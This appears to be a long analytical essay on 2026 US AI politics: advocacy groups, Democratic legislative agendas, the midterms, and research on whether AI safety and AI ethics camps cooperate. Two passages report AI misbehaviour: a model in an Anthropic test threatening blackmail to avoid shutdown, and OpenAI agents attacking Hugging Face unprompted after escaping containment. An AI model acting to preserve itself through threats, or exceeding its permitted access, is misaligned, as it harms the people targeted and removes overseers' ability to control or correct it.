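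He was largely right about the group's origins. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) relays a Fox News review of incorporation records that list Center for AI Safety staff as the first employees. Steinhauser has confirmed that the center looked for a conservative leader. The center replied to Schachtel that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better, an odd position for an organization that Open Philanthropy had funded generously.

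Kremer replied that she had never taken money from Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Open Philanthropy, and did not know who he was. She also said that Humans First was independent by the time she joined. But in the summer she acknowledged that it had not yet repaid the center's loan, and she would not say how large the loan was. Her critics' question about the group's funding is fair as long as she does not disclose the amount.

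The claim about censorship is much weaker. People plotting to protect Anthropic, the effective altruists' favorite AI company, would be unlikely to start by asking politicians to refuse its money. Allen and Kremer also have long records of saying what they want.

The founders' background also doesn't make the public's anger fake. In July, The Dossier's *Astroturf Exposed* (2026) reported that left-wing activists were organizing some of the supposedly conservative data-center protests, and Fox News found several of them thinly attended. But the Dossier article also cites Gallup polling in which about 70% of Americans oppose data centers in their own communities. At a protest in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter met more than 30 people, including Republicans, Democrats and people who belonged to neither party. They had come to stop a data center, and most knew little about Humans First beyond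 its name.

The charge still damaged the group. In Transformer's view, it contributed significantly to the April rebranding because Sacks and other critics had influence with Trump. If that is right, accelerationists broke up the left–right group within weeks of its launch, mostly by accurately identifying who had started it. Disclosing the loan from the start might have prevented some of the damage.

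### Votes, bills and data centers

None of these projects was responsible for the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium, which came three months before the superintelligence statement. Bannon and the child-safety groups opposed the moratorium for their own reasons. The statement was out by the time Congress declined to put preemption in the defense bill that winter, but the Democrats' threat to block the bill is a simpler explanation for that decision.

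These efforts have produced few new rules. Congress has not banned superintelligence, and Florida's bill stalled in the House that March. Trump did not set up the approval system that his supporters asked for in May. Nothing suggests that their letter prompted the export-control action against Anthropic a month later. The White House accord in September left release decisions to the companies.

Public opinion has moved further, at least on data centers. The share of Republicans who think data centers are mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 24% in January 2026 to 42% by the autumn, according to Pew figures that Boise State Public Radio cites. Humans First probably followed this change more than it caused it, since its bus tour only began in September. But the tour gave Republican candidates in close races another worry, as Talcott (2026) pointed out in *Sitting RNC member breaks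 with Trump on data centers*.

The bus finished in San Francisco after more than 8,000 miles, with stops outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. By then Humans First had a 13-point charter, which opposes using data centers for unconstitutional surveillance, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»*. AI ethics advocates could readily support that point. A few weeks later Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress, so from January 2027 safety groups will need Democratic committee chairs at least as much as Bannon's listeners.

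## Civil rights, jobs or catastrophe: the contest for Democrats

Well before Democrats won control of the next Congress, they were hearing three arguments for regulating AI. Civil-rights groups warned them about biased software and surveillance, unions about jobs, and safety advocates about catastrophe. A member of Congress can accept all three, but they lead to different bills, and a party can push only a few bills at a time.

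Some Democrats were also close to the industry. In December 2025, after Speaker Mike Johnson refused to reconvene a bipartisan task force on AI, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries set up a Democratic commission. MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats' AI panel's conflicts* reports that Josh Gottheimer, one of its co-chairs, would have supported a moratorium on state AI laws if states could still deal with problems such as harm to children. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* relays The Lever's finding that all five commission members had received unusually large support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. Advocates of strict rules on bias or extinction risk would need to win over Democrats like these.

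### What each campaign asked for

The main civil-rights proposal was the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced on December 2, 2025. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, joined the sponsors at their press conference, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025). The bill covers algorithms that affect people's rights and livelihoods. It would require independent audits and let people sue, neither of which Colorado's 2024 act did.

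Companies would have to tell people about such a system in a notice of no more than 500 words. LegisLetter's *H.R. 6356* adds that state attorneys general could seek penalties of $15,000 per violation or 4% of a company's average gross revenue. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Civil Rights Act* argues that the law has to prevent harm from algorithms because people often learn of it too late. A tenant, for example, may never see how software scored other applicants.

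The House sent the bill to committee on the day Clarke introduced it. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action as of June 2026.

Civil-rights groups worked on more than biased decisions. In September 2026 the Leadership Conference published *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a set of seven essays. Their subjects include access to jobs, disability, the placement of data centers, surveillance by immigration authorities, state law and voting, but none of the essays is about catastrophic risk.

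The labor agenda was less clearly centered on one bill. The AFL-CIO had opposed the June draft that would have displaced state AI laws, and its technology arm wanted protection against "anti-worker outcomes". Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed a fund, financed by taxes linked to data-center equipment, to retrain workers and help employers keep them. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio introduced a bill to make data centers pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. Both proposals appear in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

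Data centers fit awkwardly into a labor program because building them creates construction work. They became a political issue mostly through electricity bills. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that utilities sought or won more than $34 billion in rate increases in the first nine months of 2025, over twice as much as a year earlier. That November, Georgia voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates utilities. Rates also rose because of the cost of modernizing the grid, but data centers were easier to blame because people could see them and knew who owned them.

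Safety advocates put their demands in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and others asked for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. They argued that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen also signed, although the letter does not mention discrimination or jobs. Some safety advocates also wanted an international agreement, and Bernie Sanders argued for one.

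### Sanders's panel

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, has campaigned for workers throughout his career. In the spring of 2026 he held a press conference on AI with leaders of unions representing nurses, teachers, flight attendants and auto workers. The speakers argued that companies wanted to use AI to destroy labor's bargaining power. Nathalie Maréchal, who would soon criticize Sanders harshly, attended and was impressed, though she was wary of a few phrases he seemed to have picked up from safety advocates. Sanders had also proposed a moratorium on building data centers.

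In late April, Sanders hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". His guests were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher David Krueger, and two scholars from China, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Sanders said that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". He wanted governments to pause AI development and negotiate a treaty, as they had with nuclear weapons.

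Krueger explained the metaphor by arguing that the companies are building agents that act for long periods without supervision, and want them to do everything people can do. The companies are also using AI to automate AI research, which could produce systems far smarter than people within a few years. Krueger thought five years was possible and would be surprised if it took 20. People would then lose their economic usefulness, then their power over the future, and eventually the resources they need to live, much as other species have lost their habitats to human projects.

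Zeng disagreed with him about the ending. He thought a superintelligence could also learn compassion and live alongside people and animals.

Tegmark cited an Anthropic experiment as evidence. Anthropic told a model that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. and gave it emails showing that the executive responsible was having an affair. Both the executive and the affair were invented. The model threatened to expose him, though nobody had told it to use blackmail. The test is a good reason not to give such a model control of a real company's email, but it is much weaker evidence that the model wanted to survive.

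He also celebrated what he jokingly called the "Bernie to Bannon coalition".

### Bender, Hanna and Maréchal respond

Emily Bender, who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, played clips of the panel on their podcast on May 4, with Maréchal as their guest. Much of the hour-long episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), is mockery, but it also contains some serious arguments.

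Maréchal mainly complained that the panel hid human responsibility. In debates about nuclear weapons, she pointed out, everyone understands that people decide how many to build and when to use them. Sanders's guests instead attributed the danger to an imaginary future being, which she said took attention away from those who build AI, deploy it and profit from it. Hanna argued more specifically that if an AI agent damages a hospital's or a government's systems, someone chose to connect it to them, and that talk about "autonomous" machines distracts from that choice.

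I think the complaint applies more fairly to Krueger and Tegmark than to Sanders, who said that rich people had built the runaway train he described. Bender noticed this too. She suspected that the safety advocates had won Sanders over because they sounded as though they wanted to hold technology companies to account.

Events that summer partly supported both sides. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without any human telling them to, so one can no longer treat loss of control as purely imaginary. But OpenAI had chosen to test the agents' hacking skills and failed to contain them, which is the kind of decision Hanna wanted people to examine.

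Maréchal also criticized the politics of the alliance. In her account, Sanders knows that the technology industry behaves badly and that effective altruists are fighting the tech right, so he concludes that effective altruists must be his friends. She called this the "enemy of my enemy is my friend" fallacy and thought far too many people in Washington were falling for it. She said effective altruists made this easier by paying for congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Bender added that neither effective altruists nor the tech right represented most people's interests.

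The label "fallacy" is correct in that a shared opponent does not give two groups the same aims, but politicians seldom need more from allies than votes for the same bill.

People at progressive nonprofits had given Maréchal a better argument for the alliance. They told her to ally with safety advocates and gradually teach them to care about discrimination and poverty, since the same policies would help with both sets of problems. She replied that this was impossible because the existential risk is "made up".

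That doesn't follow. An independent audit that finds racial bias in a hiring program helps the applicants even if some of the audit's supporters were hoping to catch a rogue AI. A more practical weakness in the nonprofits' argument is that legislators have to specify what auditors must look for. Illinois's frontier law requires audits but doesn't require any of them to test for bias.

Bender doubted that an AI treaty would work because nuclear treaties restrict governments' own weapons, whereas private companies build AI. But the Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to regulate private chemical plants and admit inspectors. Whether inspectors could detect a secret training run is a harder question.

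### Did Sanders change the subject?

Sanders seems to have added catastrophe to his agenda without dropping jobs. Even at the panel, he brought up labor and data centers. Hanna acknowledged this but objected that he did so in passing and spent most of the time on doom.

His moratorium also joins the two causes better than a speech could. Towns worried about electricity bills, unions worried about automation and researchers worried about superintelligence can all support a halt to construction, and each would get at least part of what they want.

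In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on advanced systems until the department was staffed and had safety rules in place. It would generally cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state frontier laws. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

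But it would do little for people whom existing software treats unfairly, because a landlord's scoring program uses far less computing power than that. Sanders had connected catastrophe to jobs and data centers, issues he already worked on, but the connection to discrimination was much weaker.

Other Democrats combined the causes differently. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a sponsor of the AI Civil Rights Act, held a hearing on surveillance in September. Her witnesses included a co-founder of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a mother who said her son had died after following ChatGPT's advice, and Amba Kak, who helps lead the AI Now Institute. News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI* quotes Jayapal citing warnings of extinction from researchers and chief executives as another reason for "structural change". She was planning a bill to require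 AI companies to obtain a federal charter, as banks do. Jayapal put the ethics camp's issues first and used the extinction warnings to make them more urgent, which is close to what the nonprofits had recommended to Maréchal.

### What voters cared about

Polls gave safety advocates little reason to lead with extinction risk. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. The finding is fairly credible because the foundation would presumably have preferred a different result. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports it without giving the wording of the question or the size of the sample.

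People do support precautions when pollsters ask about them directly, as most respondents did in the poll that accompanied the superintelligence statement. But someone can support a safety test while seldom thinking about superintelligence, and may not change their vote over it.

Voters had stronger feelings about data centers. In August 2026 survey researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults about having one built in their community, and 65% were against it, including 52% of Republicans. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, the researchers' article in Talking Points Memo, reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs when asked to explain their opposition in their own words. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers, and one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before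 companies deployed it on a massive scale.

In this survey, people mentioned the environment more than twice as often as distrust of AI or its makers, although safety advocates sometimes treat anger at data centers as support for their cause.

The November exit polls are harder to interpret because sources describe the subject of the question differently. NBC News found that 23% of voters considered it "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe the subject as data centers, whereas Crowell & Moring and others describe it as "AI and data centers". If the question covered both, the combined 56% could include voters who feared for their jobs, disliked the noise of cooling fans or had read about rogue AI agents, with no way to tell them apart.

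CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports similar results from its exit poll of thousands of voters, some interviewed in the weeks before Election Day. More than half called data centers a major factor. Most also thought AI was doing more harm than good, and those voters opposed local data centers. So views on data centers and AI are related, even if data centers matter more to many voters.

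Neither poll shows that AI decided the election. Nazzaro and Frazin note that voters cared more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, had an incentive to rank AI higher among the causes of the backlash, but he put it at "maybe the fourth or fifth" in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

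### The November results

On November 3, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, counting two independents. They took six governorships from Republicans, according to Lau and colleagues. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers or related construction, including a ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine.

Several winners had made data centers central to their campaigns. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate two years after the cryptocurrency industry helped remove him. His supporters attacked the Republican, Jon Husted, for voting to give data-center developers tax breaks. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott. Abbott had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development" but later promised to stop issuing permits for data centers. Hinojosa told voters that his pause existed "in name only".

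Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in the House. So did William Lawrence of Michigan, who campaigned mainly against local data centers and also wanted a pause in AI development.

The August survey is some evidence that the issue helped Democrats. Opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and the association held after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The association still might not be causal, since people who already disliked Trump could have turned against data centers because he defended them.

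### Plans for the new Congress

Three days after the election, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that the party was preparing legislation on both AI systems and data centers. It was less clear who would be in charge of that legislation. Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own powers, as Lau and colleagues report. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee with the House. He lost the leadership election on December 1 to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position on the joint committee.

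Oversight is likely to come before new laws. House Democratic committee leaders had already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026). On October 7, Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that called for enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release, and mandatory incident reports in response to "catastrophic" risks, according to Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026). Democrats on the tax-writing committees wanted to consider taxing AI and data centers.

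The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus began on November 19 with two Democrats and a Republican as co-chairs. It plans to endorse bills, brief members after serious incidents and connect them with outside experts. Its announcement, Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), lists the dangers as catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security, but does not mention discrimination or workers. Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) found this notable given the White House's hostility to regulation.

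In late November, Representative Delia Ramirez of Illinois and 26 other House Democrats began a separate inquiry into surveillance, writing to 12 technology companies about their contracts with the Department of Homeland Security. They warned that the department was treating "entire communities as data points" (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

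The table shows which of the three causes appear in nine of these plans. It counts surveillance as a civil-rights issue.

| Plan | Civil rights | Jobs or data centers | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reports to Congress within 48 hours | No | No | Yes |
| Cantwell's framework | No | No | Yes |
| Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act | No | No | Yes |
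| Sanders and Casar's superintelligence ban | No | No | Yes |
| Warner's proposals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Taxes on AI and data centers | No | Yes | No |
| Jayapal's federal charter for AI companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ramirez's inquiry into Homeland Security contractors | Yes | No | No |

Catastrophic risk appears in seven of the nine entries, jobs or data centers in three, and civil rights in two. Both civil-rights entries are mainly about surveillance, and neither is about biased decisions on jobs, loans or housing.

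A different selection would change these numbers, but probably not the order of the first two. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists five bills or planned bills to audit, test, restrict or shut down advanced models, four more on hacking and security flaws, and three on data centers. It also expects Democrats to press for civil-rights legislation.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act could help both camps. It would let people sue developers when an AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. Crowell & Moring discusses it as a response to hacking. But rejecting a job applicant because of her race is also unlawful, so a civil-rights group would have reason to ask whether the final text covers discrimination.

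### Did one cause crowd out the others?

Hanna argued on the podcast that existential risk was "taking all the other oxygen out of the room". Her example was SB 1047, the California bill on frontier models, which she said had prevented policies on discrimination, labor and copyright. The example is weak, because Governor Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. Bender also pointed out that the Senate had devoted one of Schumer's nine AI forums to existential risk. She meant to show that senators were not ignoring the subject, but the other eight forums were left for other subjects.

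Congress paid more attention to AI during 2026. At a House roundtable in April, members raised concerns ranging from chatbots handling government data to sexual deepfakes. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, discussed the military's use of AI in Iran and the technology's effects on the climate, while Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction" (AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)). By the autumn Ansari was an original backer of the superintelligence ban and wanted a pause at the top of the party's agenda on "day 1", though nothing suggests she had stopped caring about the climate.

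Clarke, who sponsored the AI Civil Rights Act, also became a founding member of the safety caucus, which suggests that attention to AI safety need not come at the expense of civil rights.

Attention to these issues grew unevenly. Catastrophic risk gained the most in Congress, partly because of the summer's incidents, and data centers gained the most among voters. Civil-rights advocates got hearings and letters about surveillance but little visible progress on biased decisions. Merve Hickok told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money from the rival AI camps had polarized policymakers over AI safety when civil rights needed more attention.

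The safety camp's success is still a poor explanation for why the civil-rights bill stalled in the House. Republicans held the majority there, and the bill's best-known sponsors are all Democrats. The neglect was also not new. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had complained that an earlier Senate roadmap on AI raised civil-rights issues but offered nothing substantive to address them.

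In the last week of November, most of the statements that Hendrix and Jackson collected were about an Nvidia story that had little to do with bias, jobs or runaway AI. Trump had helped to restore the company's chief executive, who had resigned in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese agent.

The real shortage is of Republican votes. With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Trump has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Frontier safety has Republican sponsors, and the new caucus has eight Republicans, counting its co-chair. A bill on algorithmic discrimination would need votes from a party whose leader calls such rules "woke".

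Once Democrats control the House committees, they can open investigations without Republican votes. The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026) notes that a chair can do so without a vote of the full House. Civil-rights groups may therefore find hearings more useful than bills in 2027. A committee could, for example, demand a hiring-software company's records of how often its product rejects Black applicants.

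Two days after the election, more than 50 civil-rights, consumer and technology groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to keep the industry's allies out of those chairs. Demand Progress, ARI, Encode and the Tech Oversight Project led the effort, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. The groups wanted chairs who would refuse money from industry super PACs, protect stronger state laws, and support binding rules for "workers, consumers, and children". They could make these requests without agreeing on which rules should come first.

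## How far the two camps worked together

Co-authorship is better evidence of lasting cooperation than a joint letter, because writing a research paper together takes months. It is weaker evidence of political cooperation, because most researchers never lobby Congress, and advocates could form an alliance without writing papers together. Three recent studies cover cooperation in research.

### Who writes papers with whom

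In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the computer scientists Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences. They counted a paper as safety if it matched only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", as ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and as mixed if it matched both. Only 9.5% of the 6,442 papers were mixed.

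Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking those who had written one together. About 83% of the links joined authors in the same category. A chain of up to five links connected a safety author and an ethics author in 16.9% of possible pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

These figures support a divide, but a less dramatic one than the "schism" Roytburg and Miller describe. They found that 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both lists. They also warn that contact between the camps depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths from one camp to the other. But when they shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that dependence comes from the general shape of the network, in which a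 few prolific people write with many others.

The study's network results pool data from 2020 to 2025, and the data leave out the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. The study therefore could not have detected a change in relations between the two camps after Trump returned to office.

### What researchers write about each other

Researchers can also read and answer each other's work without co-writing papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for this kind of engagement in 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers by safety laboratories and researchers. They had a language model score each paper on how directly it engaged with the other camp and how far it combined the two camps' concerns, then used the scores to sort the papers into four groups.

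| Group | What the paper does | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignores the other camp or mentions it only in passing | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | Engages with the other camp mainly to reject its position | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Covers both camps' concerns but not their disagreements | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Discusses the disagreements and combines the concerns | 1.2% | 2.1% |

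The high rate of disengagement is less alarming than it looks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the camps, but they can't identify a refusal from their scores. A paper on how robots explore a room would count as disengaged even though it has no particular reason to discuss biased lending.

The difference in confrontation is more informative. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side's position, which fits Häggström's impression that most calls to be quiet came from the ethics camp. The numbers are small, though, at 26 ethics papers and six safety papers.

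Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves. Their agreement with the model was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but because of those changes, the final figures are not an independent check.

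The two camps studied many of the same problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Their work overlapped most directly on human values. A typical bridging paper takes a method from safety research, such as training a model on people's preferences, and examines an ethics question about it, such as whose preferences should count. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with protecting models from adversarial attacks, a large part of safety research.

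The two camps also shared less ground on public oversight than one might expect, given that Arnold and Toner had based much of their proposed truce on audits and incident reports. Public oversight came up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side but in only one of the 21 from the ethics side. Ethics researchers do care about oversight, since they discussed it in seven of their 26 confrontational papers. Some of the people best placed to work with safety researchers on audits were apparently writing about those researchers as opponents.

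Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the camps to study cases where one safeguard undermines another. They cite earlier research in which methods for reducing toxic speech made language models biased against marginalized groups. A developer who measured only toxicity would have thought the model had improved. Catching the problem requires testing for both effects, which few researchers who work in only one camp have a reason to do.

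They collected their papers by July 9, 2025, less than six months into Trump's term, and their engagement figures combine all the years. But they have published the dataset and code, so other researchers could add newer papers and compare periods.

### The view from a shared conference

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds an annual conference that tries to bring the two fields together. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) recruited most of its participants through the 2026 conference. It surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17 of them about whether the field should do more research with human subjects.

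Technical researchers collaborated with other disciplines the least. Several interviewees thought the camps had similar goals and mainly needed help finding each other. Of the others, one said the conference still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence", and another thought the attempts to bridge the camps "didn't quite work this year".

Survey participants also rated four possible harms from AI by likelihood and severity. They rated biased decisions and human extinction as higher risks than the other two, with no clear difference between technical researchers and those who study AI's social effects. The sample may explain this agreement, because people who consider the extinction risk "made up", as Nathalie Maréchal does, would probably not attend a conference partly devoted to it. The result is otherwise surprising, since much of the quarrel in 2023 was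 about whether extinction was likely enough to discuss.

Bo and colleagues' study is the only one of the three whose data were all collected after January 2025. They surveyed people only once, so they cannot tell whether the participants had become friendlier towards the other camp or had always been unusually open to it.

### Who signed what

The lists of organizations that sign advocacy groups' letters are a different kind of record. Tracking the organizations that clearly belong to one camp is more useful than measuring the overlap between whole lists, calculated as the number of shared signatories divided by the number of distinct ones. Most signatories belong to neither camp, so two lists could overlap heavily just because the same unions and environmental groups had signed both.

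ARI and Encode signed the May 2025 letter against the moratorium alongside DAIR, Data & Society and EPIC. In November, Demand Progress repeated the letter's warning about civil-rights violations and biological weapons word for word when it asked Congress to keep preemption out of the defense bill.

Two months after the May letter, the ethics camp launched a campaign called the People's AI Action Plan without the safety groups. It was a response to the White House plan that Trump was about to publish. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who lead the AI Now Institute, objected to AI "that's used on us, not by us". The coalition behind the campaign wanted secure jobs, working public institutions, safe online spaces for children and affordable energy. It also wanted the people affected by AI to be able to decide that some systems should never be used. At its launch the plan was mostly a statement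 of goals, and the coalition left the details to its members' work.

The institute's announcement lists 88 members, including DAIR, Data & Society, EPIC, the Algorithmic Justice League and the service workers' union SEIU. It does not list Encode, ARI, the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety.

The organizers may not have invited the safety groups, but the groups also had a reason to stay away. The coalition dismissed the White House plan as a gift to the industry before it came out, whereas ARI found a good deal to praise in it afterward.

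This coalition had one link to the safety camp. Economic Security California joined the People's AI Action Plan, and its sister organization co-sponsored SB 53, California's frontier AI law, with Encode.

The Future of Life Institute, from the safety camp, organized the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, and DAIR, AI Now and EPIC, from the ethics camp, did not sign it. Public Citizen and Tech Justice Law supported both the declaration and the People's AI Action Plan.

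In June 2026, more than 130 groups signed a letter opposing the Obernolte–Trahan draft, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). A copy of the letter from the advocacy group Check My Ads lists Data & Society and the Center for AI and Digital Policy among the signatories. ARI and Encode were already campaigning with Demand Progress against preemption. The Center for AI Safety, one of the best-known organizations in the safety camp, did not sign either of the Demand Progress letters, the People's AI Action Plan, or the declaration.

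A statement from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies workers' pay and conditions, is better evidence of agreement because it supports a law instead of opposing one. Its signatories ask Congress for a strong federal framework to help working people deal with AI. They include the AFL-CIO, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Data & Society, ARI and Encode. But the statement calls for guardrails only in general terms and leaves the hard choices unresolved.

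Among safety groups, ARI and Encode do most of the work with the ethics camp, usually by supporting campaigns about present harms. Both are lobbying organizations that need partners to win votes, while a research group such as the Center for AI Safety needs partners less.

The American Federation of Teachers, which belongs to neither camp, took part in more of these efforts than most groups in either camp. It signed the May 2025 letter, joined the People's AI Action Plan and supported the workers' statement. It also signed a letter against the moratorium from Encode and three children's groups, and a May 2026 letter from the Tech Oversight Project (2026) calling for an end to talks on a preemption bill. A teachers' union has to think about both jobs and children, so it can find something to support in almost any of these coalitions.

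### OpenAI's restructuring

The campaign over OpenAI's corporate structure looks like a promising example of joint action. OpenAI wanted to free its business from its nonprofit parent's control. Encode and The Midas Project opposed this from the safety side. The San Francisco Foundation and other California charities also objected and pressed the state's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and in October it completed a revised restructuring after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

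The objectors had different aims. Safety groups wanted the nonprofit to be able to restrain the company if its technology became dangerous. The charities were more concerned that assets meant for the public would end up with investors. Both aims required the attorneys general to examine the deal, so each group could help the other without adopting its priorities.

The groups in this campaign acted in parallel more than jointly. The campaign is also weak evidence about the ethics camp in particular, because a community foundation's concern about charitable assets is different from research on biased algorithms. It does show that safety groups could find allies on an issue that didn't require belief in runaway AI.

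### Separate sources of money

The two camps' best-known donors are different, though a large shared donor could bring them together by paying them to work on the same project. Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment, according to *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). DAIR's early money came from other foundations. Omidyar Network comes closer to backing both camps because it supported California's two audit bills, but endorsing a bill is different from funding both camps' research.

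The ethics camp's funding is hard to total for comparison with that $336 million. A grant for alignment research is easy to recognize as AI safety funding, but a grant to a tenants' rights group may pay for work on screening software without mentioning AI in its title. Comparing grants by their labels will therefore exaggerate the safety camp's advantage, though the remark about "money and presence" suggests that people at the conference noticed one.

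Separate funding might also make the quarrel worse, because each camp has to persuade donors that its own problem is the urgent one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some funders encourage confrontation rather than cooperation between the camps, but they can't tell from their data.

### AlgorithmWatch sets its terms

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated systems, Loi and colleagues explained in September 2025 the conditions on which the group would engage with work on long-term risk. They wrote that the group takes such risks seriously and is willing to borrow forecasting and other quantitative methods, but that the work must take account of justice and people's autonomy and must not hand political choices to a technical elite.

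Loi and colleagues object mainly to how the expected loss of life from AI is calculated. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone, the expected loss is 80 million lives, counting only the eight billion people alive today. Counting a trillion people who might otherwise live in the future adds ten billion, and no program against biased hiring could prevent a comparable loss. They add that the 1% comes from experts' guesses about something that has never happened, so the result looks much more precise than it is. They conclude that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as this method dominates.

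This is a strong objection to longtermists who calculate that way. It is weaker against a safety advocate who fears a catastrophe within 20 years and counts only people already alive. An expected loss of 80 million lives is enormous, but one can still weigh it against war or poverty, and reasonable people can dispute the 1% estimate.

Loi and colleagues were at least partly wrong about the politics. They attributed some of the influence of effective altruism and longtermism to a good fit with Silicon Valley and the current US administration, but a month later Trump's AI advisers were attacking the safety camp.

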